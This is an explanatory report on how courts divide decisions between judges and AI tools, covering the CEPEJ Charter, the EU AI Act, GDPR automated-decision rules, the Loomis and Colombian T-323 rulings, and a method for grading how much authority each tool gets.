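# Dividing decisions between judges and AI tools: legal limits, ethical principles and accountability in courts

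## What AI tools do in courts and what the CEPEJ Charter asks of them

Courts use artificial intelligence (AI) to transcribe hearings, remove names from judgments, route new filings, estimate whether a defendant will reoffend and draft orders. Some of this work affects the outcome of cases, so someone has to decide which steps a tool may take and which a judge must take. Much of Europe's guidance on this comes from the European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ), a body of the Council of Europe, which is a human rights organisation separate from the European Union. CEPEJ adopted an ethical charter on AI in judicial systems in 2018 and has since added more practical documents.

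A judgment contains many decisions. When a builder sues over an unpaid invoice, for example, the judge has to decide whether the claim was filed on time and in the proper form (admissibility), what work the builder did and how well (the facts), what the contract and the statute require (the law), how much the customer must pay (the remedy) and who pays for the proceedings (costs). The recognised power to settle any one of these questions is a decision right.

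A court can leave all of these rights with the judge and still let a tool change the result. Suppose the judge reads an AI summary of the file that omits the email in which the customer complained about the work. The judge then finds the facts alone, but from an incomplete record. Something similar has apparently happened. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of US federal judges in which one respondent had heard from a colleague whose AI summary of a transcript included a witness who never testified. The story is anonymous and second-hand, and the colleague evidently caught the error. Had nobody caught it, the mistake would have entered the case before the judge began weighing the evidence.

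Most court AI is decision support, meaning that a judge considers its output before deciding. An automated decision takes effect without a human having considered the individual case. However, CEPEJ's *Assessment Tool for the Operationalisation of the European Ethical Charter* (2023) warns that even a support tool can come to replace access to a judge, "if judges are encouraged not to question the AI's result". People also tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which psychologists call automation bias.

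### The main kinds of court AI

Transcription tools turn speech in a hearing into text. BABL AI's *Council of Europe Releases First AI Advisory Report on Justice Systems* mentions one in Spain among the examples from CEPEJ's first report on court AI. The work is clerical, but omitting "not" from a witness's answer could seriously mislead anyone who later relied on the transcript.

Anonymisation tools remove identifying details so that a court can share or publish a document. According to CEPEJ's *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026), a tool from Spain's justice ministry finds personal names, places and identification codes, replaces them with hyphens and lets the user go to each replacement. When a court uses such a tool on a finished judgment, a mistake can expose someone's identity but cannot change the outcome of the case.

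Sorting tools register, route and prioritise cases. Spanish lawyers send documents to the courts through a platform called LexNET. Its software now scans each new document, extracts the names and similar details, and fills in the form fields that determine where the document goes. Lawyers used to select those fields one by one. CEPEJ puts software that sets the order of cases in the same category, but the stakes can be higher than in filling in a form, because a long enough delay may decide the outcome of a dispute about an eviction or a child's residence.

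Risk scores estimate how likely a person is to reoffend or to miss a court date. According to Franssen's (2023) lecture slides on AI in criminal justice, developers model the relation between a set of variables and an outcome, test the model on new cases to improve it, and then apply it to an individual defendant, who receives a score on a scale of ten. The slides give as an example the *Loomis* case, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Clementina Barbaro, a Council of Europe official, told Euronews (2019) that such tools classify a person as being at low, medium or high risk of reoffending and also play a part in setting the length of prison sentences. The judge still passes the sentence, but the file already contains an assessment of how dangerous the person is, which is one of the questions involved in sentencing.

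Generative AI produces new text, usually with a large language model that has learned patterns from vast amounts of writing. *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings*, a 2026 Washington Post report by Wu, describes how Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, uses it. He uploads the filings and gets back a timeline of the case. He may also ask for questions to put to an attorney. In areas of law he knows especially well, he sometimes has the tool draft the ruling, but only after he has decided the case.

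That sequence matters because a draft written before the judge decides supplies a conclusion, rather than only putting the judge's own conclusion into words. A Bulgarian tool seems closer to drafting first. It analyses the case and generates a draft judicial act, and its developers trained it on anonymised decisions that judges had selected. CEPEJ classifies it under the prediction of litigation outcomes.

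### The five principles of the Charter

CEPEJ's *European Ethical Charter on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Judicial Systems* (2018) is for the companies and public bodies that design or deploy such tools, and for the officials who regulate them. In plain words, its five principles are:

1. Respect for fundamental rights. A tool must be compatible with the European Convention on Human Rights and the Council of Europe's data protection convention. It must leave intact each person's access to a judge, each side's fair chance to argue its case, and the judge's independence.
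2. Non-discrimination. Developers and courts must ensure that a tool does not reproduce or worsen existing discrimination. They need particular care where the data touch, even indirectly, on matters such as ethnic origin, religion or social background.
3. Quality and security. Court decisions that serve as training data must come from certified sources and reach the model unaltered, and the system must run in a secure environment. Judges, lawyers and social scientists should help to design it.
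4. Transparency, impartiality and fairness. Outsiders must be able to understand how the tool processes data, and independent experts must be able to audit it.
5. User control. A tool must not dictate the result, and the people who use it must understand their choices and remain in charge of them.

Full transparency under the Charter's fourth principle would mean publishing the source code, but CEPEJ accepted that trade secrets sometimes prevent this. The supplier could instead explain in clear language how the system produces its results, how well it performs and how it may err, while independent bodies certify and audit it. A court can therefore follow the Charter without having seen the source code of the software it uses.

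The fifth principle, "under user control", matters most for dividing decisions between judges and AI tools. It covers both professionals and litigants as users. A judge must be able at any moment to review the decisions and data behind a result, and to depart from that result because of the specifics of the case. A litigant must be told in understandable language whether the tool's solution is binding, what other options exist, and that legal advice and a court remain available. Litigants must also be told of any earlier AI processing of their case, and they may object to it so that a court hears the case directly.

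The 2018 Charter's wording on judges is slightly weak, since it states that professionals should "continue not to be necessarily bound" by a result. CEPEJ's *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025) are firmer. They state that an AI output never binds a judge and that a judge need not give specific reasons for departing from one. The rule on reasons matters in practice because a busy judge would have an incentive to agree with the tool if only disagreement required a written explanation.

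The Guidelines are less clear on whether a judge can keep the tool switched off. They rule out mandatory use and give judges a right to opt out of AI suggestions, but they also recommend that procedural law regulate the system's use in advance so that judges need not activate it. Perhaps the law is meant to determine when the software runs, while the judge decides whether to look at its output, but a court that writes its own rules would have to make this explicit.

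An appendix to the Charter grades uses of AI by how far CEPEJ was willing to encourage them, with caution increasing as tools move from finding material towards judging a person. CEPEJ most encouraged better search engines for case law, chatbots that help the public find legal information, and analysis of a court's own workload. Scales of typical compensation in civil disputes require "considerable methodological precautions". CEPEJ wanted further scientific study before courts profile judges or try to anticipate decisions. It had the "most extreme reservations" about algorithms that calculate an individual's risk of reoffending.

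### Legal status and later documents

The Charter is not binding. Writing as president of CEPEJ's working group on judicial time management, Oberto (2024) classes it as soft law in *Artificial Intelligence and Judicial Activities*. He treats the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, a treaty, as hard law. In a note that accompanied the Charter, CEPEJ (2018) hoped that the principles would become "a concrete reference point" for professionals, institutions and politicians.

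The Charter carries more weight than its status suggests, for two reasons. First, CEPEJ asked those who build and use the tools to review their practice regularly, explain why they had not applied any of the principles, and include a plan for applying them. Second, the Charter's first principle restates obligations that already bind Council of Europe states as parties to the European Convention on Human Rights. If a court's use of software denies someone a fair trial, it violates the Convention regardless of the Charter's status.

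CEPEJ adopted the Charter in December 2018. According to the Council of Europe, it was the first European text to set out ethical principles for AI in judicial systems. The Assessment Tool, which followed in December 2023 and was revised in June 2025, turns the principles into 29 questions for the officials who buy or develop a system. The Council of Europe's *Cyberjustice and AI* page dates a short information note on judicial professionals' use of generative AI to February 2024, and the full Guidelines on that subject came in December 2025. All of these documents are guidance, whereas the EU AI Act, which treats many tools that help judges apply the law as high-risk, is binding in the European Union.

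### How much courts use AI

CEPEJ keeps a public catalogue of court technology, the Resource Centre on Cyberjustice and AI. Oberto counted 92 AI systems from Council of Europe states in it in 2024. By June 2026 CEPEJ put the total at 176 tools, of which it had added 51 in 2025. Of those 51, 33 offer decision support, 25 provide information and assistance, 14 sort or allocate work and 11 anonymise documents. Only two predict the outcome of litigation. (Many tools fall into two categories, so the figures overlap.)

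The total is a rough measure. It includes pilots, older digital systems with little AI, and general chatbots such as Gemini and Copilot. Some countries report the modules of one system separately, and federal states may run similar tools under different names. The catalogue is better evidence of trends than of the number of tools. It shows a move towards language models that help with research and drafting.

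CEPEJ also notes that it has had no reports of fully automated decision-making "without any human supervision". This is only partly reassuring, because it depends on what national contacts and other users choose to report. The statement also does not rule out automated decisions by a system that an official monitors in bulk, without considering any individual case, since that is supervision in some sense.

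A separate survey on generative AI from October 2025, described in CEPEJ's Guidelines, went to 43 member states, and 33 answered. Of those, 46% confirmed that their courts use generative AI. Among the states that did, 74% named off-the-shelf products such as ChatGPT or Copilot and 52% named customised ones; states could name both. The most common uses were summarising documents and other editorial help, and no state mentioned using generative AI to estimate legal outcomes numerically. The Charter's 2018 background study discussed at length "predictive justice", meaning software that forecasts rulings, but courts have since taken up summarising and drafting far more readily.

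A state could answer yes to that survey even if only a handful of its judges used a chatbot. Jaitley and colleagues surveyed judges directly, in what they believe is the first study to use a random sample of federal judges, according to Northwestern University's *Federal judges report broad adoption of AI tools* (2026). In December 2025 they emailed 502 of the 1,738 bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges in their study population, and 112 replied (22.3%). More than 60% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so daily or weekly, and 38.4% had never used any tool on the list. Westlaw's AI research tools were the most widely used, at 38.4% of respondents, compared with 28.6% for ChatGPT.

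Jaitley and colleagues give a margin of error of about nine percentage points, which does not account for the possibility that judges interested in AI were more, or less, willing to answer. In response to a later question about what they used AI for, 51% chose "I don't use AI in my work", including 15 judges who had just reported using some tool. The share of respondents who use AI is therefore about half or about three-fifths, depending on the question.

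The judges used AI most often for legal research (30.0%) and document review (15.5%). Just 1.8% used it to draft documents that they file in cases. Only 4.5% said that AI "informs" their decisions, and 1.8% (two judges) said that it "makes" them, but the questionnaire did not define either word. Most of the judges who research the law with AI evidently do not regard this as informing a decision, although choosing authorities is an ordinary part of reaching one. Surveys that ask about AI in "decisions" will therefore probably miss much of its influence.

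CEPEJ wrote in 2026 that AI reportedly makes legal work faster, but that there is so far no evidence that it makes justice fairer or decisions more accurate. According to the same report, this is partly because countries have not yet set up systematic ways to collect and analyse data on what their tools do.

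## What the law reserves to a human judge

Before a court divides work between judges and AI tools, it must find out which decisions the law reserves to a judge. No single statute lists them. In the European Union, the AI Act, data protection law and national statutes together determine them, and every Council of Europe state must also respect the right to a fair trial. These rules mostly stop a machine from deciding a case alone, but they are much less clear about whether a judge may sign whatever the machine proposes.

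### How the AI Act classifies court tools

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, resembles product safety law. It bans a few uses of AI, puts heavy duties on the suppliers and users of high-risk systems, and places few requirements on most other software. One ban, in force since February 2025, prohibits using only profiling or personality traits to predict that a person will offend. This is narrower than CEPEJ's description of it as a prohibition on crime prediction systems. Otherwise the Act lets courts use AI, subject to conditions.

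Those conditions depend on whether a tool is high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. Point 8(a) covers systems meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, and apply the law to "a concrete set of facts". It also covers similar tools in arbitration, mediation and other alternatives to court. Recital 61, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, limits the coverage of these alternatives to proceedings whose outcome has legal effects for the parties.

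According to the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, a page of worked examples, a tool falls under point 8(a) if it helps with either the research or the application of the law, although the wording of the point could suggest that it must help with both.

Whether an AI tool is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which the supplier specifies, as the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* explains. A judge's signature on the result does not exempt the tool. The law firm Cuatrecasas, summarising the Commission's draft guidelines, notes that human involvement does not rule out high-risk status.

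Providers of general chatbots did not design them for courts. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. A court that told its judges to draft judgments with an ordinary chatbot might therefore become the chatbot's provider. The legal position is less clear when a judge does this on their own initiative.

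A tool can fall within point 8(a) and still avoid high-risk status. Article 6(3), which the European Commission's *Article 6* page reproduces, exempts systems that pose no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, including because they do not materially influence the outcome. The supplier has to show that the tool does one of four things:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as labelling a new claim as a contract or an inheritance case.
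- It improves something a person has already finished, such as the style of a judgment.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
- It prepares the ground for an assessment, for example by grouping similar claims by their facts.

None of these exemptions applies if the tool profiles people, meaning that it automatically processes personal data to evaluate their characteristics or behaviour. An Annex III system that does this is always high-risk. For example, a tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending is high-risk even if its supplier says that it merely prepares the judge's assessment, because it evaluates a person.

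Suppliers decide for themselves whether they qualify for an exemption. They must document the assessment before the tool goes on the market and give the documentation to national authorities on request. They must also enter the tool in an EU database. The EU simplified the database entry in 2026 but kept both duties. A court buying a tool that its supplier considers exempt should probably ask for the documentation too, since it contains the supplier's account of why the tool will not affect outcomes.

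Much of the detail comes from guidelines that are not final. The Act gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish them, but the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) did not appear until 19 May. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reports that the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of the year. Even the final version will not be binding. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) states that only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

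### Three tools under the test

The Commission says point 8(a) does not cover a tool that transcribes a hearing, separates the speakers and corrects legal terms, because recording what people said is not research or interpretation. It accepts that transcripts may become evidence and that mistakes in them may affect fundamental rights, but this does not change the tool's purpose. The same applies to a search function that finds when a topic came up in the recording. Point 8(a) could apply if the software also summarises the testimony or selects the key arguments.

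The scheme classifies tools by their purpose, which limits what it covers. A transcription error could decide a case, yet none of the high-risk duties apply to the transcriber. A court therefore still has to assess separately how much damage a tool's errors could do.

A case-law summariser is harder to classify. A public database of judgments might let people search in ordinary language and summarise the decisions it finds. This helps judges research the law, so it falls within point 8(a), but the Commission exempts it as a narrow procedural task. The exemption no longer applies if the tool reads the facts of a pending case, picks the relevant precedents and suggests how they apply. The tool is then high-risk because it does part of the judge's legal analysis. Both products could look nearly identical to the judge, with a search box and a list of cases with short summaries, but they differ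 in whether the user enters a topic or the facts of the dispute.

The draft-judgment generator is the clearest case of the three. It analyses the facts and the parties' submissions, finds the applicable law, and writes the reasoning and the decision. The Commission treats it as high-risk on both grounds. Even when the stakes are low, as in small claims or payment orders for undisputed debts, a tool that drafts the ruling is too directly involved in the decision to qualify for any exemption.

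Whether a tool is exempt also depends on when it is used. A tool that improves the style of a judgment the judge has already written is exempt. So is one that compares the judge's finished draft with the case file and lists factual questions the draft does not seem to address, as long as it does not suggest the answers.

Suppliers also cannot avoid high-risk classification by treating a product's parts separately. The Commission gives the example of a system for repetitive cases that extracts facts from each claim, finds similar past decisions and proposes text for the new decision. Extracting and grouping the facts might be exempt by itself, but the Commission assesses the system as a whole and finds it high-risk because the combined output may influence the decision. Software that allocates cases by judges' specialisms and workload is outside point 8(a), but that could change if it also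 assessed whether the court has jurisdiction. A tool that sorts incoming claims loses its exemption once it recommends whether to admit them, unless it makes only technical checks.

In one of its examples, the Commission treats a tool that reconstructs a chronology of events from the evidence as falling outside point 8(a), reasoning that the tool organises material without evaluating it. This is hard to accept, because nobody can build a useful chronology from thousands of pages without choosing which events to include. An omission can mislead the judge as easily in a timeline as in a summary. The final guidelines may deal with this. Until then, a court would be sensible to treat such a tool with more caution than its classification requires.

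### What high-risk status requires, and from when

The law allows high-risk tools, but suppliers must meet standards of accuracy, documentation and security, and public bodies such as courts must assess a tool's effect on fundamental rights before using it. Human oversight is the duty most relevant to the division of authority between judge and tool.

The consolidated text of Article 14 on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Suppliers must enable those people to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it for faults, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. The people overseeing the system must also be able to stop it, and to disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular situation. Article 26 requires whoever uses the system to assign oversight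 to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

All of this gives the judge the means to disagree with the draft, but does not ensure that the judge reads it. A generator with clear warnings and an easy way to reject its text might satisfy Article 14 even if judges accepted every draft. The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, but no equivalent for judgments. Under that rule, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

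The EU AI Act comes closest to reserving decisions for judges in Recital 61, which states that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Administration of Justice* (Manos, Technitis and Sykiotou, 2026) cites the recital for the view that AI should complement judges and never replace them. That is a natural reading, and courts will probably follow it. However, recitals guide the interpretation of an EU law but don't create duties, and no article of the Act repeats the sentence. "Human-driven" is vague enough that a judge who approves an AI tool's draft after thirty seconds could claim to satisfy it.

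The high-risk duties do not yet apply. They were due in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, which include court tools. The European Parliament and Council gave the delay partly because there were too few technical standards to tell suppliers how to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), its research service's running timeline, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on suppliers' quality management.

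If a system is already in use before 2 December 2027, the duties generally apply only once its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities, which presumably include courts, must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. A draft-judgment generator that a court installs in November 2027 and leaves unchanged could therefore run for more than two and a half years without meeting Article 14. During that time, any limits on it would have to come from other law.

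### Automated decisions and the SCHUFA ruling

Data protection law already applies, and it regulates decisions rather than products. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them, as a court judgment does, or affects them in a similarly significant way.

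The GDPR's ban on solely automated decisions, in Article 22, has three exceptions: the person explicitly consents, a contract between the person and the organisation requires the automated decision, or EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. Only the last is of much use to a court. Because of it, the GDPR does not reserve judgments to humans absolutely. Article 22 would not prevent a parliament from authorising automated payment orders with suitable safeguards for the people affected.

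Criminal courts come under a parallel law, the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016. Article 11 requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises the decision and guarantees at least the right to human intervention. It also prohibits profiling that leads to discrimination on the basis of sensitive data such as ethnic origin or health. Both laws cover courts, but ordinary data protection authorities may not supervise courts acting in their judicial capacity, so in practice a party would often have to raise a breach on appeal.

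Both laws cover only decisions made "solely" by automated means, which leaves room to argue that neither applies if a person signs the decision. The EU Court of Justice made that argument harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21). A woman had been refused a loan after SCHUFA supplied a negative assessment of her. When she asked how it had reached her score, SCHUFA described its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision.

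The Court disagreed and held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the third party that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The Court was worried that counting only the bank's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA could then avoid Article 22 because a human at the bank decided on the loan, and the bank could not explain a score that it had not calculated.

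If a probation service sends judges a score for each defendant, and judges detain nearly everyone the tool marks as high-risk, producing the score may itself count as the decision under the reasoning in *SCHUFA*. The probation service would then need a law that authorises such automated decisions and contains safeguards, even if a judge signs each detention order.

The Court's reasoning probably extends to judges who follow a score almost automatically, but it is much less likely to cover a judge who treats the score as one item among many. The GDPR, which the Court was interpreting, and the Directive, which applies to criminal cases, have nearly the same wording, and the gap that worried the Court would exist in a courtroom too. There are also good arguments against extending the ruling to judges. It came from a consumer credit dispute under a different law, and a judge, unlike a bank clerk,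 hears both sides, gives reasons and can be overturned.

It would be difficult to tell these judges apart, because even a judge who often agrees with the tool may have reached the same view independently from the same criminal record. A court would need to know what the judges decide when they have not seen the score, or how often they depart from it when the file contains something the tool ignores. Few courts are likely to have collected such data before a defendant asks for it.

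### Italy, France and Spain

Some countries have written their own reservations, and they draw the line in different places.

Italy has the most direct rule. Article 15 of its Law 132 of 2025 reserves to the judge every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and adopting rulings. The justice ministry regulates the use of AI for organising court services, simplifying judicial work and handling accessory administrative tasks. Until the AI Act applies in full, testing or using AI in the ordinary courts requires the ministry's authorisation.

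The article reserves nearly every decision in a case to the judge, but it reserves only the decision itself. An Italian judge is apparently allowed to read an AI tool's assessment of a witness, provided the judge then makes the assessment. The article sets no limit on how persuasive the tool may be, so a judge who adopts the tool's assessment every time would formally comply.

Under Article 47 of France's data protection law, no court decision that involves assessing a person's behaviour may be based on automated processing of personal data intended to evaluate aspects of that person's personality. A version of this rule has been in the law since 1978. The word "solely" appears only in the article's next paragraph, which deals with other decisions, so human review does not make a sentence based on a personality score lawful.

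The French rule is stricter than the Italian one on risk scores but looser on almost everything else. It does not stop a tool from drafting a judgment about an unpaid invoice, because the case involves no evaluation of the customer's personality. The meaning of "basis" is also somewhat unclear. A score that changed the outcome would presumably count as a basis, but it is less clear whether a score would count if the judge mentioned it alongside four other reasons for the sentence.

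Spain instead sorts procedural acts by how much the system does. Royal Decree-Law 6/2023 defines an automated act as one that a suitably programmed system produces without human intervention in the individual case. It allows automated acts only for routine steps and simple rulings that need no legal interpretation, such as numbering pages, issuing copies, checking that a lawyer has authority to act, archiving a case and declaring a judgment final. A proactive act is an automated act that the system starts by itself, using information from one file to send a notice or produce an effect in that file or another. In an assisted act, the system generates all or part of a draft that may support a judicial decision.

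Spain's rules on assisted acts are the most practical of the three countries' provisions. The system may generate a draft only when the user wants one, whereas the CEPEJ Guidelines leave it unclear whether software may produce a draft that no judge has requested. The user must be able to change the draft freely and entirely. It has no legal force until the judge, prosecutor or court clerk with authority over the matter validates the final text and takes responsibility for it.

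Spain's category of automated acts deserves some care because a simple step can still have serious effects. Declaring a judgment final usually needs little legal interpretation, but it can open the way to enforcement against the losing party. If the system overlooks an appeal filed on the last day, that party may lose money or a home before a person looks at the file.

### How two courts decided whether the judge had decided

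All these laws depend on being able to tell whether the judge made the decision. Two courts outside Europe have ruled on that question, one in a case about a risk score and the other in a case about a chatbot.

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, after prosecutors had linked him to a drive-by shooting. The report prepared for his sentencing contained scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool that rated him at high risk of reoffending. The judge referred to the scores when ruling out probation. Loomis appealed, arguing that he could not check the formula's accuracy because it was secret, that the scores described groups rather than him, and that the tool improperly used his sex.

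In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited the use of such scores. A judge may consider a score when deciding, for example, whether a person can be supervised safely in the community, but even then it may not be the determining factor. Judges may not use scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. They must also explain the other factors that independently support the sentence. In a separate opinion, Chief Justice Roggensack wrote that judges may consider the score but may not rely on it.

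The court also required a written warning in every sentencing report that contains the scores. The warning must state, among other things, that the formula is secret, that the scores rest on group data and that some studies have raised questions about whether the tool rates minority offenders as high-risk too often.

The problem is how the court applied its own test. The sentencing judge had said at a later hearing that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court accepted this. He may well have been right, but people are bad at identifying what influenced them, and a judge who has just defended a sentence has little reason to conclude that the score affected it. The warnings are also weak because they don't indicate how much less weight a judge should give the score.

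Colombia's Constitutional Court considered this question for generative AI in judgment T-323 of 2024. A mother had asked the courts to make a health insurer cover her autistic son's treatment without charging the usual fees. She won, and the insurer's appeal went to a judge in Cartagena, who upheld the ruling in January 2023. He had asked ChatGPT questions, including whether an autistic child is exempt from fees for therapy, and copied the answers into his judgment.

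The Constitutional Court found no breach of due process. In its view, the judge had reached and justified his decision before he used ChatGPT, so the tool had not replaced him. But the court held that AI may not replace a judge's own reasoning, and that judges who use it must be open about it and verify the output. It also ordered the body that administers the judiciary to issue guidance for judges.

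*Loomis* and T-323 lead to roughly the same practical test. An appeal court disregards everything in the judgment that depends on the tool and checks whether the remaining reasons support the result. This is easy to do because the court needs only the text of the judgment. The court can identify a judge who has no reasons except the tool's, but not one who reads the score first and then finds reasons to match. The test also fails when the tool wrote the reasons, because a fluent draft reads like the judge's own independent reasoning. The Cartagena judge was easy to check because he printed his questions and the answers. If he had pasted in the same text without attribution, an appeal court would have had much less to examine.

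### What the right to a fair trial adds

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights entitles everyone to a fair and public hearing by an independent and impartial tribunal established by law when a court determines their civil rights or a criminal charge against them.

The European Convention on Human Rights does not say that judges must be human, because the question did not arise when it was adopted in 1950. But the European Court of Human Rights held in *Guðmundur Andri Ástráðsson v. Iceland* (2020) that a tribunal must by its nature consist of judges chosen on merit, meaning both technical competence and moral integrity. It is difficult to see how software could meet that description. An AI system that gave final judgments with no recourse to a judge would very probably violate the Convention.

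It is also fairly settled that the parties must be able to see and challenge the material the court relies on, and that the court must give reasons that respond to their main arguments. In *Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023), the Court found a violation where judges had convicted a man largely on electronic data about his use of a messaging app without giving him a real chance to contest it. That case did not concern AI, but a defendant facing an unexplained risk score could make much the same complaint. On this point the Convention may protect defendants better than *Loomis*, which allowed a secret formula as long as a warning came with it.

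Article 6 does not settle how much help a judge may take. The Court looks at whether the proceedings as a whole were fair, and it mostly leaves the assessment of evidence to national judges. It appears not to have ruled yet on a case in which AI drafted the judgment or summarised the evidence. Judges have long worked from drafts by clerks and assistants without violating the Convention, and a government defending the use of AI would certainly compare it to this practice. The comparison is imperfect because a judge can expect a clerk, but not an AI tool, to give the actual reason a paragraph is there. Whether that difference matters legally will probably depend on the facts of the first case, especially on whether the national court can show that the judge went back to the case file.

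## Assigning each step of a case to a judge, a clerk or a tool

The law prohibits some arrangements and leaves courts to choose among the rest. A court can make that choice in four steps: break the procedure into decision points, rate the risk of each, decide how much a tool may do, and name the person in charge. This method draws on engineering research on automation and on the way governments rate software used for administrative decisions.

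### Finding the decision points

A decision point is any moment when a case could go more than one way and the choice matters to a party. Court rules list the obvious ones, such as admitting a claim or ordering costs. Others appear only in the daily work of the court office. For example, if a defendant answers a claim with an angry letter instead of the official form, someone has to decide whether the letter counts as a defence. A court can find these points by reading some closed files from start to finish and asking the clerks how they handled the unusual ones.

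The steps to be assigned need to be small. For example, a default judgment, which a court gives when the defendant does not respond, requires separate decisions on whether the claim reached the defendant, whether the deadline has passed and whether the law supports the claim. Ordinary software can count the days to the deadline, but it cannot determine whether the defendant moved house before the claim arrived.

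The court should also note who currently decides each point, because that person is often not a judge. In Austria and Spain, for example, trained court officers handle much of the payment order procedure.

### Rating each decision point

Five criteria cover most of what can go wrong:

- Stakes: how much a wrong answer could harm the person affected. The amount in dispute is only a rough guide, since 1,800 euros is a small sum for a bank and may be more than a month's income for a tenant.
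- Reversibility: whether someone can undo the harm in practice. A right to reopen a judgment is of little use to a person who learns of it after the deadline.
- Discretion: how much the answer depends on judgment rather than on a rule.
- Visibility: whether the next person to handle the case would notice an error.
- Contestability: whether the affected party would know about the step, understand it and be able to challenge it at a reasonable cost.

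The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* does something similar for administrative decisions. Its questions cover effects on rights, health, economic interests and ecosystems, how long those effects last and whether they can be reversed. The answers produce a percentage, which places the project at one of four impact levels, each with its own required safeguards. An earlier version, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, described decisions with the least impact as "reversible and brief" and those with the most as "irreversible and perpetual".

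A single percentage is convenient, but it can hide a bad rating on one factor. Removing names from a finished judgment involves little discretion, for example, but if the tool misses a name, the court can't take it back once it has spread online. Stakes, reversibility and discretion should probably each limit the tool's authority, so that one bad rating is enough to lower it. A court can more easily improve visibility and contestability. If nobody would notice an omission in a summary, the court can require links to the original passages, or give the tool less authority if links don't help.

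Discretion is the hardest criterion to rate, because people are often unsure how much of it they use. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), a study from Duke University, suggests a way to measure it. The researchers trained a separate machine-learning model on each magistrate's decisions in misdemeanour bail hearings in Harris County, Texas. They then examined which variables mattered most to each magistrate and whether similar cases had similar outcomes. If a model can reproduce a magistrate's decisions from the charge, the defendant's age and the criminal record, the magistrate may be following something close to a rule. If it cannot, the magistrate may be responding to facts about the individual that are not in the court's data.

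This method cannot easily distinguish careful judgment from inconsistency, because a magistrate who set bail at random would also be hard to predict. Decisions can also be easy to predict because the magistrate is consistently prejudiced, so predictability alone does not justify giving the step to a tool trained on those decisions. A court could use such a model to find the steps that need a closer look, but it would still have to ask what the law requires at each one.

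### Choosing a level of authority

The idea of grading a machine's authority comes from engineering. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed a framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and to what extent. They divided these functions into gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do and carrying out the choice. A designer can automate each to a different degree. A court transcription tool, for instance, may gather information with almost no human help while people do everything else.

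Their paper drew on a ten-level scale that Sheridan and William Verplank had developed in 1978 for remotely controlled undersea vehicles. At the lowest level, the human does everything. Around the middle, the computer suggests an action and carries it out if the human approves. One level higher, it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. At the top, the computer decides everything and ignores the human.

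A court can manage with five levels:

1. Inform: the tool finds, transcribes or arranges material, and a person draws the conclusions.
2. Draft: the tool fills in a standard form or puts into words what a person has already decided.
3. Recommend: the tool proposes an answer, which has no effect unless a person adopts it.
4. Act unless stopped: the tool's answer takes effect after a set time unless a person intervenes.
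5. Decide: the tool's answer takes effect without a person considering the case.

On this scale, a draft written before the judge decides counts as a recommendation, whatever the supplier calls the product. At the fourth level, a clerk who has one afternoon to check 400 pending actions will not really consider any of them. The tool is then in effect deciding, and data protection law may well treat the results as automated decisions.

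The scale is more useful for writing down what a tool may do than for predicting how well the arrangement will work. Jamieson and Skraaning, drawing on twenty years of realistic simulator studies of complex process control, write that models from this field have been of little use in predicting performance. A court would still have to test whether its clerks catch a tool's mistakes at the level it has chosen.

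A court should also ask whether it needs generative AI for the step. Under the CEPEJ Guidelines, courts should first identify the need, then compare conventional and new technology and choose the most suitable and least risky option. For example, calculating a deadline is arithmetic, which a simple program does more reliably than a language model.

### Overrides, failures and records

For each step, the court then names someone who can override the tool. That person must be able to see the original documents and change the result without asking the supplier or a manager for permission.

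The court also has to plan for a tool that stops working, or that keeps running but makes mistakes nobody notices, for instance after the court changes a form. The fallback should not leave a party worse off. If a filing system goes down on the last day for a defence, the defendant should not lose the right to respond. CEPEJ wants courts to remain able to return to their previous systems if generative AI does not objectively improve the service. To do so, they need staff who know the old process as well as the software for it, and a court where no clerk has sorted a claim by hand for five years may no longer have such staff.

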